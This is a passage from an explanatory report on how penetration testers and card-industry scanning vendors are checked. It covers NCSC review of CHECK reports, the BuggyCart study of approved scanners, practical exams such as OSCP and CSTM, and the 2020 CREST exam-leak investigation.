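Only a Team Leader who took part in the test may write the report, and the primary Team Leader must sign it off. The report opens with a summary for non-technical readers that covers the system's overall security, the worst impact the testers achieved, and the main findings and recommendations.

The report must then give the dates of the test, the systems inside and outside its scope, any sampling, and any restrictions the customer imposed. A short list of findings is less reassuring if the test of the grants website lasted two days and excluded the payment system.

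For each vulnerability, the firm identifies the affected machines, describes the likely impact on that customer and proposes a solution. The firm must not favour one vendor's products. If the full solution would take too long, it must suggest something the customer can do sooner.

The firm rates each vulnerability as high, medium, low or informational. It may add a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method of rating severity on a scale up to 10, but the score cannot replace the rating. The firm bases the rating on the severity of the flaw, the harm it could do to the customer and any protection already in place. For example, a scripting flaw with a middling CVSS score might deserve a high rating on the grants website if it allowed an attacker to approve payments, but a low one if a second official had to confirm every payment by telephone.

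These ratings are more useful to the customer than a score alone, but competent firms may disagree about them. They also make it easier for a firm to please a customer who wants fewer serious findings. NCSC limits this by requiring the firm to explain any reduction in severity.

### How NCSC checks the work

A CHECK firm's contract with its customer must allow the firm to give NCSC a copy of the test report. Firms submit reports on systems classified below SECRET through a secure portal. For systems classified SECRET or above, the customer keeps the report and shows it to NCSC on request. NCSC therefore regularly sees reports from ordinary paid work, whereas CREST relies mostly on documents the firm has selected.

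Some customers understandably dislike NCSC receiving their penetration-test reports, because the reports describe ways into their systems. NCSC has tried to reassure them that only authorised people can see the reports and that it will never "name and shame" an organisation. It uses the reports to check firms' work and to identify weaknesses that recur across government and critical infrastructure.

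NCSC assesses firms when they join and samples their work at random during the year. Neither the Scheme Standard nor the Buyer's Guide says how many reports NCSC reads, what share fall short or what the penalty is for a poor one. NCSC shares the results only with the firm, so a buyer cannot find out whether the firm's recent reports were good. Firms also sign an agreement with NCSC and follow a separate document on working practices, and these may set out the penalties more fully.

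In an article for testers, Cradduck reports that NCSC has increased the number and frequency of its reviews, and that these found too many reports that were still "tool output dumps". He also warns that a primary Team Leader could lose CHECK status if reports don't meet the criteria. A firm with only one Team Leader would then be unable to do CHECK work. Cradduck doesn't mention any case of this happening, and the firm he writes for has an interest in presenting the scheme as strict.

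The older guidelines were more explicit. They are undated and list Windows NT, an operating system from the 1990s, among the main areas of expertise, so they may not reflect current practice. Under them, NCSC would tell a firm about its concerns and expect it to fix the problems. It would then monitor the firm more closely if necessary, and could finally start a formal dispute. A firm that failed to supply its reports, or refused to let NCSC observe its work, could lose its membership. NCSC also attended selected tests, and firms were supposed to give it five working days' notice of each job. The current Standard and Buyer's Guide don't mention NCSC attending tests.

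### What a reviewer can see

Reading reports is a good way to catch certain kinds of bad work. A reviewer can spot scanner output that nobody has interpreted, a severity rating that makes no sense, or a recommendation that the customer could never carry out. The dates may also show that the firm allowed only two days to test a large system.

Some evidence suggests that these are the right problems to look for. Knowles and colleagues concluded from their interviews that the market was failing clients when the parties agreed the scope of a job and when the firm reported its results, and that these stages needed standards more than the testing itself did. However, clients can't see missed vulnerabilities, so they would have complained more about reports even if the misses were the bigger problem. The providers in the study knew more about the testing but had less reason to criticise it.

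Like the client, a reviewer at NCSC may be unable to tell from a report that the tester missed a serious flaw. Suppose one tester changes the application number on the grants website and discovers that any farmer can read any other farmer's application. A second tester doesn't think to try this. The second report may be well written, with accurate ratings and sensible advice about several smaller flaws, but nothing in it would show that the most serious one is missing. NCSC requires the report to explain how the tests met the agreed scope, but not to list every attack that the testers tried without success. Such a list would let a reviewer notice that nobody had tried to open another farmer's application, though it wouldn't show whether a tester had tried the right attack but carried it out badly.

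NCSC could learn more about missed vulnerabilities from the reports it already holds. If one firm tested the grants website this year and another tested it next year, NCSC could check whether the second firm found vulnerabilities that were already there during the first test. It could also check whether a firm consistently reports fewer access-control flaws than its competitors on similar systems. Neither comparison would be conclusive, because websites change between tests and some firms have more careful customers. The Buyer's Guide doesn't say whether NCSC makes such comparisons.

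## How card-industry scanning vendors are approved, and what they miss

The card industry partly addresses the problem of missed flaws by testing the companies that scan merchants' websites. Before the PCI Security Standards Council approves a scanning vendor, the vendor must test its product on a laboratory system that contains known vulnerabilities. This comes closer to measuring a detection rate than anything CREST or NCSC asks of a penetration-testing firm. But when researchers tried several approved products on a practice website in 2019, all of them certified the site while it still had serious flaws.

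### Why merchants need the scans

A merchant that accepts cards needs an account with a bank, called its acquirer, which collects the money from card payments. The acquirer wants evidence that the merchant meets PCI DSS, and how much depends on the merchant's size, as Rahaman, Wang and Yao explain in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019). Merchants with more than six million card transactions a year need an on-site audit, and those with between one and six million may need one. Smaller merchants mostly fill in a questionnaire about their own security and have their systems scanned from outside.

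The PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) lists five merchant questionnaires that include a vulnerability scan. Merchants who use them must obtain a passing scan from an approved scanning vendor (ASV) at least once every three months. The vendor examines the systems that the merchant exposes to the internet, such as its web server, and rates the severity of each vulnerability. The merchant passes if the report contains no vulnerabilities of medium or high severity. Otherwise, it fixes the problems and repeats the scan until it passes. The vendor then provides an attestation that the merchant can show its bank.

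Version 4 of PCI DSS extended the scans to online shops that leave payment to another company. Such a shop may never handle a card number, but an attacker who controlled its website could change the link to the payment page and send customers to a fake one. The PCI Security Standards Council added the requirement because criminals were breaching these merchants "at alarming rates".

The rule requires a scan only every three months, which is long enough for attackers to exploit many new flaws. The Council's 2024 guide cites figures from the security company Qualys showing that attackers exploited a quarter of 2023's high-risk vulnerabilities on the day they became public and another half within 19 days. A shop that passes a scan could therefore be exposed to a new flaw for almost three months without breaking the rule. The Council recommends more frequent scans but doesn't require them.

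### How a vendor gets onto the list

The PCI Security Standards Council examines a scanning company, then its employees, then its product, and finally adds the company and product to a public list. *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017), version 3.0, describes this process most clearly, although some details may have changed since. The Council already had *Technical and Operational Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors (ASVs)* (2006) when it issued its first *Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010).

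The company has to be a legal entity with suitable insurance. It describes its experience, discloses any allegations of fraud, and gives contact details for two clients from the past year. Several rules concern conflicts of interest. A vendor can't scan a business that it controls or has invested in. If a customer uses the vendor's own firewall, the vendor must disclose this in a document attached to the scan report. If the vendor recommends one of its own products as a fix, it must mention alternatives from other suppliers.

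At least two employees must qualify. Each needs at least a year's experience of vulnerability scanning or penetration testing and two years in other areas of security, plus either a recognised certificate such as CISSP or two further years of experience. They also take a five-hour online course and a multiple-choice examination with a pass mark of 75%, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendor (ASV) Qualification*. The course covers topics such as choosing which systems to scan and calculating severity scores. Employees take another examination every year, remotely and unsupervised, and no part of this process requires them to find a vulnerability.

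The product has to do so. The Council calls it a "scan solution", which covers the software, the vendor's methods and reports, and how its employees review the results. Gill Woodcock, then the Council's global head of programmes, told Goodspeed (2020), in *What to Know About the Approved Scanning Vendor Program*, that vendors may use other companies' commercial scanning tools as well as their own scripts and manual analysis.

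An independent laboratory chosen by the Council runs the test. Under the 2017 agreement, the Council doesn't receive the technical details and cannot overturn the laboratory's findings. A vendor may appeal only if it failed for reasons outside its control, such as a fault in the laboratory's equipment. This arrangement partly protects the technical result from the Council's interest in vendors' fees. CREST has no comparable separation because its own employees judge applications.

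### How a vendor stays on it

Vendors must requalify every year. They pay the fees, put their employees through the training again and pass another laboratory test, which includes newly published vulnerabilities. The Council also considers feedback from their customers. A vendor that significantly changes its product in the meantime must tell the Council, which may order a new test. A firm accredited by CREST goes through a full re-assessment only every three years.

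The consequences of failing the annual test follow a fixed timetable. If a vendor due to requalify on 1 March hasn't passed by 31 March, its entry on the public list turns red and it enters "remediation", a period for correcting the problem. If it still hasn't passed by 30 May, the Council revokes its approval and removes it from the list. The vendor then has until 29 June to pass and return to the list without applying again.

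A vendor in remediation can normally continue to scan merchants, so for about two months a shop could get a valid pass from a product that had failed its own test. The red entry warns buyers, who get no such warning about a CREST member with an upheld complaint. But it doesn't show why the vendor is in remediation, which can also result from missing a fee or a training deadline. The PCI Security Standards Council refers further questions to the vendor. Test results are confidential, so buyers also can't compare the scores of two approved products.

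The Council can revoke approval immediately for other violations, such as cheating in an examination, poor service or giving the Council false information. The vendor must then wait six months before reapplying, unless it wins an appeal.

### The BuggyCart experiment

To find out how these products performed for an ordinary customer, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop called BuggyCart from OpenCart, free software that real merchants use. It had customer accounts, a shopping basket, a checkout and a dummy payment service. They planted 35 vulnerabilities in it, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect. By their reading of the Council's rules, 26 of those 29 were serious enough that the shop should have to fix them to pass.

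In April 2019 there were 97 approved vendors. The researchers chose four that seemed reputable, were reasonably affordable and covered a range of prices. They added two companies that sold PCI scans without the Council's approval, because they had noticed some website owners using such companies. They signed up under the shop's name, like any other customer, and spent $1,198 in total.

The researchers first had each scanner check the shop with all the flaws in place. They then acted like a merchant who does the minimum needed to pass, making only the repairs that the scanner demanded before ordering another scan. Once the shop had its certificate, they counted the flaws that remained.

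| Scanner | Approved | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left after certification | Of these, detected but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

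Scanners 1 and 4 share a row because Scanner 4 ran on Scanner 1's system, so the four approved vendors provide only three independent results. Price was a poor guide to quality, at least in this small group. Scanner 1 cost $2,995 but detected only as much as Scanner 4, which cost $495, and less than Scanner 2, which cost $2,190.

The best approved scanner detected 72% of the flaws, and the other approved ones detected between 55% and 59%. One unapproved scanner detected as many as the weakest approved one, while the other detected far fewer. Rahaman and colleagues declined to conclude that unapproved scanners are worse, because they had tested only two. The sample doesn't support a precise estimate for the whole approved list either. But the researchers deliberately picked vendors that looked good, which, if anything, should have raised the detection rates.

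The number of flaws left in the shop includes both those a scanner missed and those it reported but certified the shop anyway. The table leaves out six other planted flaws that no remote scanner could have found.

### Flaws the scanners missed

The scanners did worst on flaws in the shop's own code. SQL injection flaws, for example, let an attacker run database commands by typing them into a form. The researchers planted one in the customers' login page and one in the administrators', and all six scanners missed both. They also all missed a cross-site scripting flaw in the page where customers edit their profiles. Of the eight flaws the researchers classed as web-application problems, Scanner 2 detected two and the others detected none.

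Some of the missed flaws were more basic. The shop allowed unlimited attempts to guess a password and accepted passwords shorter than eight characters. It also let customers log in over an unencrypted connection, so anyone able to intercept the traffic could read their passwords. No PCI scanner reported this last flaw, although Rahaman and colleagues point out that it is an automatic failure under the Council's guidelines.

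The scanners did look for the difficult flaws. The shop recorded between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each scanner, many of them attempts to find hidden pages or insert unexpected text. The researchers suggest that scanners sometimes fail to find the vulnerable page, and sometimes find it but use a test that doesn't trigger the flaw. The researchers often couldn't tell which had happened.

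A merchant could not solve the problem simply by adding a scanner designed for websites, either. The researchers tried four. Two were commercial products from the companies behind Scanners 2 and 5, and they found none of the web flaws that the PCI scanners had missed. The other two were open-source tools. w3af found the unencrypted login, and ZAP found the SQL injection in the customers' login page but not the one in the administrators' login page.

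Scanner 2 also falsely reported a SQL injection flaw. It sent the shop an odd piece of text and detected a change in the page, which can mean that the database has processed the text. The page had changed only because the shop stored the text in a hidden field used to switch currencies. The researchers had to rewrite this harmless code to get their certificate, while both real SQL injection flaws stayed in place. A human tester might have avoided this mistake by checking what had changed on the page.

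### Flaws the scanners found but let through

All six scanners detected that the shop's database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet. Under the Council's guidelines, the shop should fail for this. Only Scanners 2 and 5 required the researchers to fix it. The others reported it as low severity or informational and certified the shop. Scanners 1 and 4 also detected that the shop's security certificate (the file that proves a website's identity to a browser) belonged to a different web address, but did not fail the shop for it.

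Some of these decisions were legitimate. For example, a shop may allow its staff to log in to the server remotely, and the researchers agreed that this needn't fail a scan if the login is well protected. Scanner 5 let three detected flaws through, only one of which should have blocked the certificate under the researchers' classification. Scanners 1 and 4 let seven through, five of which should have blocked it. Scanner 2 was the only product that required a repair for everything it counted as a vulnerability.

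Severity scores leave some room for disagreement. Tenable, which sells PCI scans, tells customers they must resolve every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher to pass. Rahaman and colleagues worked out most of their scores with a standard calculator, and a vendor could reasonably score a borderline flaw lower. This doesn't excuse the open database or the mismatched certificate, because the guidelines cover both explicitly.

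The PCI Security Standards Council's *Frequently Asked Question* on denial-of-service attacks explains that a website must not fail a scan because of a flaw that only lets an attacker make the site unavailable. The scan exists to protect card data, and taking a shop offline doesn't in itself reveal anyone's card number. But a shopkeeper who takes a pass to mean that the site is secure may not realize that an attacker could still take it offline.

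Merchants can also dispute a failure. HelpSystems' *Disputes*, written for users of another scanning service, lists three grounds: the finding is a false positive, the merchant has some other protection in place, or the flaw falls under one of four exceptions to the scoring rules. At Tenable, a certified engineer reviews the merchant's evidence and accepts or rejects the dispute. Merchants need this process because scanners raise false alarms, as Scanner 2 did, but it also gives a vendor's employee discretion over whether a paying customer passes. The BuggyCart researchers got certificates for a vulnerable shop without disputing any findings, so they didn't test how vendors use this discretion.

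### Flaws no remote scan can find

The remaining six flaws were in how the shop stored data. BuggyCart kept customers' full card numbers in its database in readable form, together with the cards' three-digit security codes. It also stored its administrators' passwords unencrypted. A scanner that examines a website from outside can't detect any of this. The Council doesn't expect it to, and the researchers included the flaws to show how much even a perfect scanner would miss.

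For most merchants, the questionnaire is supposed to cover this gap. Rahaman and colleagues reviewed the 340 questions in the version for merchants that store card data. Of these, 271 concerned company policies or features of the merchant's software that an outsider couldn't check automatically. The other 69 concerned the security of networks, systems and applications, and a scanner could verify 31 of them. The bank therefore has to trust the merchant's own answers to more than 90% of the questions, unless the merchant is large enough to need an audit.

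The researchers found no direct legal penalty for a false answer. A card company may fine a merchant whose failure to comply leads to a breach, but by then the criminals have the card numbers.

In 2013, criminals stole details of 40 million cards from the American retailer Target after exploiting weaknesses in its internal network, which an external scan doesn't reach. Target had been certified as compliant with PCI DSS. It was big enough to need an on-site audit as well as scans, so the breach is a warning about the wider certification system and provides little evidence about scanning vendors in particular.

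### Flaws in real shops

Rahaman and colleagues also examined 1,203 real websites that accepted card payments. They couldn't attack these as aggressively as their own, so they wrote a gentler scanner that checked for 17 of the 29 flaws. It found that 1,031 of the websites (86%) had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and that 520 had two or more.

Much of the 86% may reflect a disagreement over what should count as a failure. The most common of these flaws, on 63% of the websites, was a missing safeguard on scripts loaded from other sites. Without it, a shop won't notice if somebody tampers with the script. The researchers gave this flaw a very high severity score, but only one of their six commercial scanners had reported it. They also assumed that most of the websites had passed a scan, because banks require it, but they didn't see the certificates.

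The results for the open database are more informative, because every commercial scanner in the first experiment could detect that flaw. Fifty-nine websites had it. It appeared on 27 of the 105 websites taken from the bottom of a popularity ranking of a million, but on none of the 288 taken from the top. In these cases, a vendor probably let the flaw through, the merchant left the server out of the scan, or the shop had no current scan and its bank hadn't noticed. It is less likely that a scanner failed to detect the flaw.

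### How a merchant can choose a lenient scanner

The merchant chooses the scanner and pays for it, while the bank, the card companies and the customers rely on the result. A merchant that mainly wants its certificate has good reason to prefer a scanner that finds little. The BuggyCart researchers had to remove 21 flaws to pass with Scanner 2, including two that required changes to the shop's software, but only ten to pass with Scanner 1. Choosing Scanner 1 would have saved a real shop a good deal of work at each of its four yearly scans.

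A merchant could easily find that product. Scanners 1 and 2 offered free trials of 30 and 60 days, with the same features as the paid versions, and the researchers completed all their tests of both within the trials. A merchant could try several vendors this way and keep the one that asked for the fewest repairs, without lying to anyone or understanding the flaws it was leaving in place. If its bank checked only for a passing report from a company on the Council's list, it would see nothing wrong.

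A merchant who wants a strict scanner has a harder task. It could run the same trials and choose the vendor with the longest report, but some of the extra findings might be false alarms, and it wouldn't learn about flaws that every vendor missed. The laboratory's results are confidential, so the merchant can't consult them. Rahaman and colleagues concealed the names of the products they tested because some vendors forbid customers to publish comparisons, so a merchant can't use their results to avoid the worst products.

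Vendors also have a reason to be lenient. As Rahaman and colleagues observe, a company that makes certification easy may earn more, while a rigorous one may lose customers who are tired of failing. The Council's independence rules ban gifts and restrict the sale of unnecessary products, but merchants still choose the vendor. The experiment shows that merchants can shop for a lenient vendor, but not how many do. Plenty of them probably just accept whichever vendor their bank suggests.

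### Why the laboratory test doesn't prevent this

Every approved vendor had passed a laboratory test, yet the approved products missed between 8 and 13 of BuggyCart's 29 detectable flaws. The Council told the researchers that its own test systems leave out vulnerabilities scoring below 4 on CVSS. This can't explain the result, because all the flaws that remained when Scanner 2 certified the site scored above 5.

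The laboratory may test a different service from the one merchants receive. Its test covers the whole "scan solution", including the employees who interpret the results, but the scans of BuggyCart ran automatically, with no involvement from the vendors' staff. A vendor also knows when it is taking the laboratory test and can assign its best people to it, as a penetration-testing firm might put its one good tester on a trial. A product that reports a flaw in the laboratory may still classify the same flaw as harmless when a customer is waiting for a certificate.

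A vendor could also adjust its product to find only the flaws in the test, if the laboratory used the same ones in the same places every year. The Council told Rahaman and colleagues that preventing this was one of its priorities and that it constantly updated the test systems. It also passed their paper to the companies that run those systems. The 2017 requirements don't set a minimum share of the flaws that a product has to find, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the test is, even if it changes every year.

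Outside the laboratory, the Council relies heavily on complaints. It told the researchers that it routinely warns vendors or removes them from the list after customer feedback. Vendors must tell each customer about the feedback form when they finish a job. This should work reasonably well against a vendor that raises false alarms or doesn't answer the phone, but it is much less useful against a lenient one. A merchant who passes easily has no reason to complain and may not know that the scanner missed anything.

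The Council can audit a vendor at any time. Vendors must also keep their scan results for three years and hand them over on request, so after a breach the Council could check whether the vendor had missed the flaw or found it and let it through. But the most direct check would be to repeat Rahaman and colleagues' test by setting up an ordinary-looking shop with planted flaws, buying scans without revealing who is asking, and seeing which vendors certify it. The researchers tested six products this way for less than $1,200 in scanning fees, although building the shop took far more work. The Council could reuse such a shop with different flaws each time, and unlike the researchers, it could remove the vendors that failed.

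## What OSCP and other practical examinations show about a tester

The card industry's laboratory test shows whether a scanning product can detect known flaws. Practical examinations similarly test what people can do. In OSCP, the best known, candidates have almost a day to break into a set of machines, then another day to write up how they did it. A pass is good evidence that someone can find a way into an unfamiliar system, but much weaker evidence that they would find the other ways in, which a client also needs to know about.

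### A day with six machines

OffSec, the training company that runs OSCP, sets out the exam's rules in its *OSCP+ Exam Guide* (2020, last edited April 2026). Candidates connect from their own computers to a private network of six vulnerable machines while a proctor monitors the session remotely. They have 23 hours and 45 minutes, and OffSec expects them to eat and sleep in that time.

Three of the machines stand alone, and each is worth 20 points. A candidate earns ten for getting in as an ordinary user and ten more for then gaining full control, a step called privilege escalation. If one machine hosts a photo gallery, for example, she might upload a program disguised as a photo and use it to run commands from the website's own account, which has few rights. That would earn the first ten points. She might then notice that the machine makes its backups with a script that any user can edit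 but that runs with administrator rights. By adding a command to the script, she could gain full control and earn the other ten.

The other three machines form a small office network that uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. They are worth 10, 10 and 20 points. OffSec gives candidates a username and password for this network, as if an attacker had already stolen them. Candidates have to work from there towards control of the whole network.

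To prove they got in, candidates retrieve small text files from the machines. They must open each file in a live command session, submit its contents before time runs out, and take a screenshot that shows the contents and the machine's address. They then have 24 hours to upload a report with every step, command and output, in enough detail for a competent reader to repeat the attacks. Poor documentation can reduce a machine's score to zero, and OffSec doesn't accept missing screenshots later.

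According to OffSec's FAQ, the exam is open book, so candidates can use their notes and search the web. They can also use free tools such as Nmap, which shows which services a machine is running. OffSec bans commercial tools, programs that exploit flaws automatically, and mass vulnerability scanners such as Nessus. Candidates may use Metasploit, a large collection of ready-made attacks, against only one machine of their choice, and they can't switch to another if the attack fails.

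These restrictions keep out people who can only run a scanner. They also prevent OffSec from assessing how well a candidate handles the scanners that many testers use at work, for example whether the candidate can tell real findings from false alarms.

### Passing with 70 points and failing with 60

The pass mark is 70 out of 100. A candidate can reach it by taking over all three machines in the office network (40 points) and getting into each of the stand-alone machines as an ordinary user (30 points), without gaining full control of any stand-alone machine.

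A second candidate breaks into the same machines in the same way but leaves one stand-alone machine's proof file out of his screenshots. OffSec gives him no points for that machine, so he scores 60 and fails. He is as good at breaking in as the first candidate, but OffSec also grades whether a reader can verify the work, which a client would care about too.

The points also limit what a candidate can skip. Full control of all three stand-alone machines earns only 60 points, so nobody can pass without some success on the office network. But a candidate who takes over that whole network needs only 30 more points, and can earn them by fully controlling one stand-alone machine and getting into a second, without finding any weakness in the third.

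### OSCP and OSCP+

Until November 2024, anyone who passed the examination received OSCP, which never expires. OffSec then revised the examination and introduced a second certificate, OSCP+, which lasts three years. Candidates who pass now receive both, and keep OSCP if they let OSCP+ lapse. OffSec also abolished the up to ten bonus points that candidates could earn through course exercises.

Holders can renew OSCP+ by passing a recertification examination, passing another qualifying OffSec examination, or completing a continuing education programme. Because of the last option, a current OSCP+ doesn't prove that its holder has passed a practical examination in the past three years. A tester who passed in 2025 and renewed through continuing education in 2028 could hold a valid OSCP+ in 2030, five years after her last examination.

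The lack of an OSCP+ isn't a bad sign in itself. People who already had OSCP could get the new certificate only by taking the revised examination, which cost them $199 until the end of March 2025 and $799 after that, so an excellent tester might reasonably decide not to take it. A buyer can learn more by asking when a tester last passed a practical examination, because someone who passed OSCP ten years ago and went into management holds the same certificate as someone who passed last month.

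### The CREST and Cyber Scheme examinations

NCSC treats the CREST Registered Penetration Tester (CRT) and the Cyber Scheme Team Member (CSTM) as equivalent for CHECK Team Members, according to The Cyber Scheme, but the two examinations are very different.

CRT candidates spend two and a half hours at a computer in a commercial test centre. They answer multiple-choice and short questions and retrieve "flags", pieces of text hidden on the target machines, much like OSCP's proof files. CREST marks the answers automatically, so no examiner asks candidates how they reached them. CREST describes CRT as a test of "basic vulnerability assessment and penetration testing tasks".

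CSTM involves much more contact with an examiner. According to The Cyber Scheme's *CSTM (Cyber Scheme Team Member)*, up to six candidates work in a room with an assessor, who may award marks for a valid technique they see. The assessor then asks each candidate what their commands were for, what risks the commands carried and what result the candidate expected. Someone who can explain a command may earn more marks than someone who "just found it on a cheat sheet and it seemed to work".

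| | OSCP+ | CRT | CSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 23¾ hours, then 24 hours for the report | 2½ hours | 2½ hours, then a 15-minute interview |
| Tasks | Break into six machines and write a report | Multiple choice, short answers and flags | Practical tasks, a short report and an interview |
| Marking | Graders read the report | Automatic | Assessor watches and asks questions |
| Validity | 3 years (OSCP itself never expires) | 3 years | No period given in the Cyber Scheme's description |

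CSTM candidates also can't make up for a weak area with a strong one, whereas OSCP candidates can to some extent. They have to pass six of the seven practical areas, two of the three report criteria and five of the six interview topics, and each pass requires at least 60 marks out of 100. A candidate who excels at attacking Windows but fails two other practical areas fails the examination.

The equivalent pair at team-leader level is the CREST Certified Tester (CCT) and the Cyber Scheme Team Leader (CSTL). CREST (2021) describes two versions of CCT, one for infrastructure and one for web applications, each valid for three years. CREST (2024) announced new practical examinations for both, with first sittings expected that July. CREST suspends its more specialised certificate in simulated attacks if the holder's infrastructure CCT lapses.

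In the web version of the CSTL exam, the assessor plays the client. Candidates map the application's pages and functions, tell the "client" what was significant about their test, and answer questions about how they carried it out. The Cyber Scheme's *Cyber Scheme Team Leader (CSTL) Web Application* also requires them to show "appropriate interaction with the commissioning client". This suits the job, because a CHECK Team Leader has to dissuade clients from bad ideas as well as run tests.

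OffSec refuses to publish how many people pass OSCP or how many hold it. It says that the examination's difficulty varies from person to person, and that it doesn't want figures to encourage or discourage anyone needlessly. The Cyber Scheme doesn't give a pass rate in its description of CSTM and tells candidates only whether they passed or failed. CREST evidently keeps pass rates by employer, because it compared them during the investigation of the 2020 leak described below.

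A pass rate would be hard to interpret alone, since an easy examination can have a low pass rate if it attracts beginners. It would be useful alongside data on the candidates' experience. If most people with five years in the job passed at the first attempt and most beginners failed, the examination would at least be distinguishing experienced testers from beginners.

### Why examiners prefer practical tests

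A candidate can pass a multiple-choice test by recognising the right answer, but a tester at work has to find flaws without a list of options. OffSec says it wants to know how much of the course material each candidate understands and can apply. The Cyber Scheme likewise argues that practical tasks, questioning and report-writing measure competence more realistically than written examinations alone.

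The Cyber Scheme considers a face-to-face interview the best way to find out whether a candidate understands a technique. For example, two candidates might run the same command against a database and get the same output, so an automatic marker would give them the same score. An interviewer who asked what could have gone wrong might find that only one of them knew the command could have locked the customers' records.

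These organisations all sell practical examinations, so they have a commercial reason to recommend them. Their reasoning is still persuasive, and the employers and testers whom Knowles and colleagues interviewed also preferred practical examinations. Written questions have the advantage of breadth. The Cyber Scheme can ask about old Wi-Fi encryption, mobile apps and industrial control systems in a few minutes, but would need a lot of equipment to set a practical task on each.

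Practical tests can also fail good testers. In *Thank you for taking your assessment with the Cyber Scheme*, Richards, the scheme's lead assessor, discusses testers who fail despite clear experience and skill. Someone who works methodically through a two-week job may not be at their best in two and a half hours with an assessor watching.

### One way in, or every flaw

Suppose the photo-gallery machine has five serious flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. The OSCP candidate finds the faulty upload page after an hour, takes over the machine and earns all 20 points. Looking for the other four would waste her time, because they earn no points and she has five more machines to attack.

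On a paid test, the same approach would serve the client badly, because the client would repair the upload page and leave the other four flaws in place. The tester's detection rate would be 20%, although OffSec gave her full marks for the same work.

OffSec has good reasons to make candidates retrieve proof files. A proof file gives graders a clear result and rules out false alarms, since candidates have to get into a machine to read it. The task also rewards persistence and the ability to combine small weaknesses into a serious attack, which scanners are poor at. Some paid work has the same kind of goal. In a threat-led test of a bank, for example, the client may mainly want to know whether an attacker could reach the payment system.

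But most clients also need coverage, as the CHECK rules recognise. Examiners could measure it by planting flaws in a target, as Rahaman and colleagues did, and marking candidates on how many they find. They would have to deduct marks for false alarms, or candidates would report everything that looked odd. They would also need time to check for flaws they hadn't planted, because a good candidate may find one by accident.

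CSTM requires some breadth, because candidates have to succeed in most of its seven practical areas. The CSTL site map comes closer to testing coverage, since an assessor who knows the application can see which pages a candidate missed. A candidate could still list every page and overlook a flaw on one of them.

### What the examinations leave out

The examinations show little about how a tester plans a job. OSCP candidates receive six targets with objectives and point values already attached. They don't have to work out which systems matter to the client, notice one the client has forgotten, or explain that two days isn't enough for the test.

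Candidates also don't need to take much care to avoid crashing the systems they attack. In the OSCP exam, they can restore a crashed machine to its original state with a button, up to 24 times, and can reset that limit once. A tester who crashes a hospital's appointment system can't do that. Candidates may learn to try risky attacks quickly, a habit they would have to drop at work.

Business impact also gets little attention in OSCP. Graders can check from the report whether an attack worked, but the machines don't belong to a real business. A leaked file of customer addresses might be trivial for one company and disastrous for a women's refuge, so a tester has to know something about the client to judge the impact.

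The Cyber Scheme does more to cover these skills. CSTM candidates write about business risk in their report, and one interview topic is law, ethics, scope and risk. The Cyber Scheme's *CSTM Technical Interview Questions* (2026) contains just over 100 questions, 13 of them on that topic. An assessor might ask what belongs in a scope document, or what could go wrong when a tester scans an industrial control device. These are sensible questions, but a good answer doesn't prove that someone will be careful when short of time on a real test. Candidates can also fail one interview topic and one report criterion and still pass, so a new CSTM holder may have failed both the interview topic that includes scope and the report criterion on business risk.

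### The 2020 leak

A practical examination proves little if candidates know the answers in advance. In August 2020, files appeared on GitHub and Dropbox that seemed to show staff at NCC Group, a large British security firm, receiving coaching for CREST's examinations. One contained the line "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time", according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*. Others contained multiple-choice questions with answers.

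CREST first said that the examination material was old and no longer in use. After more files appeared, it suspended the CCT examinations for up to a month to review their contents, according to The Register's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020). The chair of CREST's British branch stepped aside because he was a director of NCC Group, and CREST appointed a former police officer to investigate.

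The investigation took a year. Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, reports that the investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and found 25 files of concern among about 400. CREST concluded that NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. An employee had discussed the examinations improperly, and others had written notes based on them. CREST held the firm "vicariously responsible" as their employer. NCC Group (2021) accepted this and stressed that the investigator had found no evidence that the firm knew of the breaches or that any candidate gained an unfair advantage. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021) reports that nobody had established who posted the files.

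CREST pointed out that NCC Group's candidates didn't pass more often than other firms' candidates, according to The Register's *Slap on wrist for NCC Group over CREST exam-cheating scandal* (2021). This is weak evidence that they had no unfair advantage, because if NCC Group entered less experienced people, coaching could have raised their results to the average. A firm's overall pass rate also can't show whether a particular candidate had read the notes.

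CREST decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for expulsion and required NCC Group to improve its security and processes. An anonymous member of the industry told The Register that he couldn't imagine CREST ever ejecting one of its biggest backers. Glover, then CREST's president, said that all members paid the same subscription regardless of size. The equal subscription doesn't fully answer the objection, because CREST also sells examinations, and NCC Group entered many more candidates than most firms.

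The decision also came from within the industry. The investigator gathered the facts, but a panel of NCC Group's peers, elected by CREST's members, considered his report and made the recommendations. CREST had already announced in May 2021 that it would keep his full report confidential (The Register, *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet*, 2021), so outsiders had to rely mostly on CREST's own account.

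CREST refreshed the affected examinations and agreed to rewrite its confidentiality agreements, which it admitted had left firms and candidates confused about what they could do to prepare. Glover also said that firms would have to make declarations about their training material as part of accreditation.

In December 2023, CREST moved all CRT exams to test centres, where candidates use a computer that CREST supplies instead of their own laptops. This makes it harder for candidates to bring in notes or leave with copies of the questions.

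Expiry dates also limit the damage from a leak. If CCT already lasted three years in 2014, anyone who passed that year with the help of leaked notes had to pass again by 2017 to keep the certificate. Someone who cheated in OSCP could keep it for life unless OffSec found out. OffSec's *Academic Policy* forbids candidates to share walkthroughs of examination machines or use other people's, but the rule is hard to enforce in private conversations.

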